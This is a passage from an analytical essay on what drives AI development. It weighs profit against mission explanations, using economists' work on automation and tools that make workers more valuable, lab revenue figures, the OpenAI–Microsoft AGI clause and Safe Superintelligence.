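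Even if Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo are right, the effect of taxes is modest. They estimate that moving to the best tax rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by about 4%. Taxes could affect whether a company automates its invoices, but they are unlikely to determine whether anybody builds AGI.

### Tools that make workers more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) look for other reasons companies might automate too much. They compare two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One tells an untrained person exactly what to do, until a robot can take over. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults and practice on realistic cases. Both could keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

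They think companies may prefer the first tool even when it is less productive. Suppose a product brings in $10 million a year, and $4 million of that goes to workers whose special knowledge lets them bargain for high pay. If automation cut the total to $9 million and the workers' share to $1 million, the owners' share would rise from $6 million to $8 million. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

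AI developers have their own reasons for building tools that replace people. Some have built their business on selling automation, and startups want to make things those companies will buy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also suspect that the AI field's devotion to AGI, which they call an ideology, influences what it develops. This fits the mission hypothesis. A manager who expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to invest in tools for workers it would soon replace.

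They argue that current AI is better suited to helping people than to replacing them. A tool that replaces a worker has to be right almost every time, but a stethoscope is useful to a doctor even though it is fallible. They cite *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the Internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to take decades to adapt to AI. Contrary to Gwern's prediction about competition, they think people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI systems, because a system that its owner can't control is bad for business.

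The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can pick out "pro-worker" AI in advance. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. Tools that let less expert people do an expert's job have mixed effects, because the expert may earn less. Gans points out that education has the same effects, and nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He also thinks the three economists don't show clearly enough what the market is failing to price. The example of the $10 million product identifies one possible failure, but a government couldn't use it to decide which tools to support.

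### Does competition leave any choice?

Barnett and colleagues deny that anyone can steer technology for long. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day.

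Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that governments have held back. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but nothing could substitute for nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Human cloning has not spread, but any advantage from it would take decades to appear. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but can't prevent it.

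The authors have an interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Fortune reports that they previously worked at Epoch AI. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accuses them of complete technological determinism. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

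Simultaneous invention shows that a useful technology often appears soon after it becomes possible. It doesn't show that every possible technology appears, because we have no list of the ones nobody developed. Competition forces companies to respond to incentives, but it doesn't determine what those incentives are. In the tax example, a ruthlessly competitive firm would buy the software at one set of tax rates and keep the worker at another.

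But that example works because the worker and the software cost nearly the same. If the software cost $5,000 a year, no plausible tax would save the job, and a country that banned it would fall behind others. So the economists are most convincing when automation is only slightly profitable, and Barnett and colleagues are most convincing when machines have a very large advantage. A cheap machine that could do any job would have such an advantage, but today's models often don't because people still have to check their work.

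### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Reuters reported in October 2025 that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion, or about 18%, from its coding agent, Claude Code. The 18% excludes revenue from programmers who use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools, and it may be out of date because the company's revenue has grown almost fivefold since then.

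These sales favor the autonomy hypothesis, because Claude Code runs on a general model and can write a program, test it and correct its mistakes without asking for help at each step. They also give some support to the services hypothesis, because customers are buying a particular kind of work, which programmers usually supervise. Companies pay far less for machines that resemble people. The bid for Character.ai was $32 million, which Anthropic takes in about every four hours at its third-quarter rate, although a bankruptcy price probably understates what companions can earn.

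Revenue is weak evidence about the mission hypothesis, because founders who wanted AGI for its own sake would still sell coding agents to pay for it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so the commitments make financial sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly. People might make such commitments because they expect general, autonomous machines to be enormously profitable, or because they want to build AGI first and have persuaded investors to pay.

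### Profitable skills or checkable ones?

The skills that machines have learned fastest are mostly those whose results a program can check. If profit determined which skills developers improve, the most valuable skills should have improved fastest instead.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Programming: rapid progress | Design and management: progress, with lapses of judgment |
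| Small market | Research mathematics: rapid progress | Poetry: little agreement on how to measure progress |

Mathematics is a better test than programming of whether profit or ease of checking matters more, because programming is both profitable and easy to check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only a few thousand mathematicians, not including professors, but more than 1.5 million software developers. Few customers would pay for a proof about prime numbers. Yet models have gone from school problems to unsolved ones in a few years, while they still make mistakes in office tasks that employers would pay a lot to automate.

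Reinforcement learning explains much of this difference, because developers can reward correct solutions to millions of mathematics problems but have no comparable way to grade millions of business plans. Skills that are harder to check have also improved. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose about sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026.

The progress in mathematics counts against a simple version of either profit hypothesis, because selling proofs could not have paid for it. It fits the mission hypothesis better, since solving a famous problem is a natural goal for people who want to build a general intelligence. But there are also commercial reasons to work on mathematics, since practice at long chains of reasoning may help a model write programs, and a famous proof is good advertising.

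### The AGI clause

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, years before it had anything to sell. This is good evidence that its founders' aims, not customer demand, started the work. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI limited Microsoft's license to technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had defined reaching AGI as OpenAI developing systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Under that definition, a machine that matched people at every task would not count as AGI if it cost too much to run, but a very profitable advertising system might.

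In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. By September 2026, according to Brockman, the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

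The 2019 terms favor the mission hypothesis, because OpenAI withheld what might have been its most valuable product from its largest investor. The later changes favor the two profit hypotheses, especially the autonomy hypothesis, because Microsoft insisted on rights to AGI that it is unlikely to have wanted if it thought AGI had no commercial value. But the original clause also gave OpenAI's board a bargaining advantage, whatever its members thought about the future of humanity, because the board could cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI.

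### When revenue and research compete

Laboratories sometimes have to choose between using chips to serve customers and using them for research. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it might not keep offering the model to developers, because it had to balance supporting current products against building future models. It withdrew the model from developers that July, after releasing GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better at many tasks and much cheaper. GPT-4.5, which did best in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, was therefore replaced by a model that was better value for work. This supports both profit hypotheses' claims about what customers want. It also fits the mission hypothesis, because withdrawing an expensive model freed chips for research.

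In December 2025, after Google released a strong rival model, Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI's staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that other projects, including the video generator Sora, would pause for eight weeks. It described the decision as favoring popularity with consumers in a disagreement with people who cared more about research. OpenAI also delayed its advertising plans, giving up some immediate revenue to protect its market position. The decision to put ChatGPT first is evidence against the mission hypothesis in its pure form, although Altman could have replied that a laboratory without customers can't afford to build AGI.

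Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made the opposite choice in 2024 when he started Safe Superintelligence. The company said its first product would be a safe machine far more intelligent than people and that it would sell nothing before then. Investors gave it $1 billion within a few months. In 2025 Sutskever acknowledged rumors that other companies wanted to buy it and said he intended to continue the work. The company is the clearest case for the mission hypothesis, though its investors presumably hope to make money eventually. In November 2025 Sutskever said the plan might change, partly because he saw value in letting people use powerful AI along the way.
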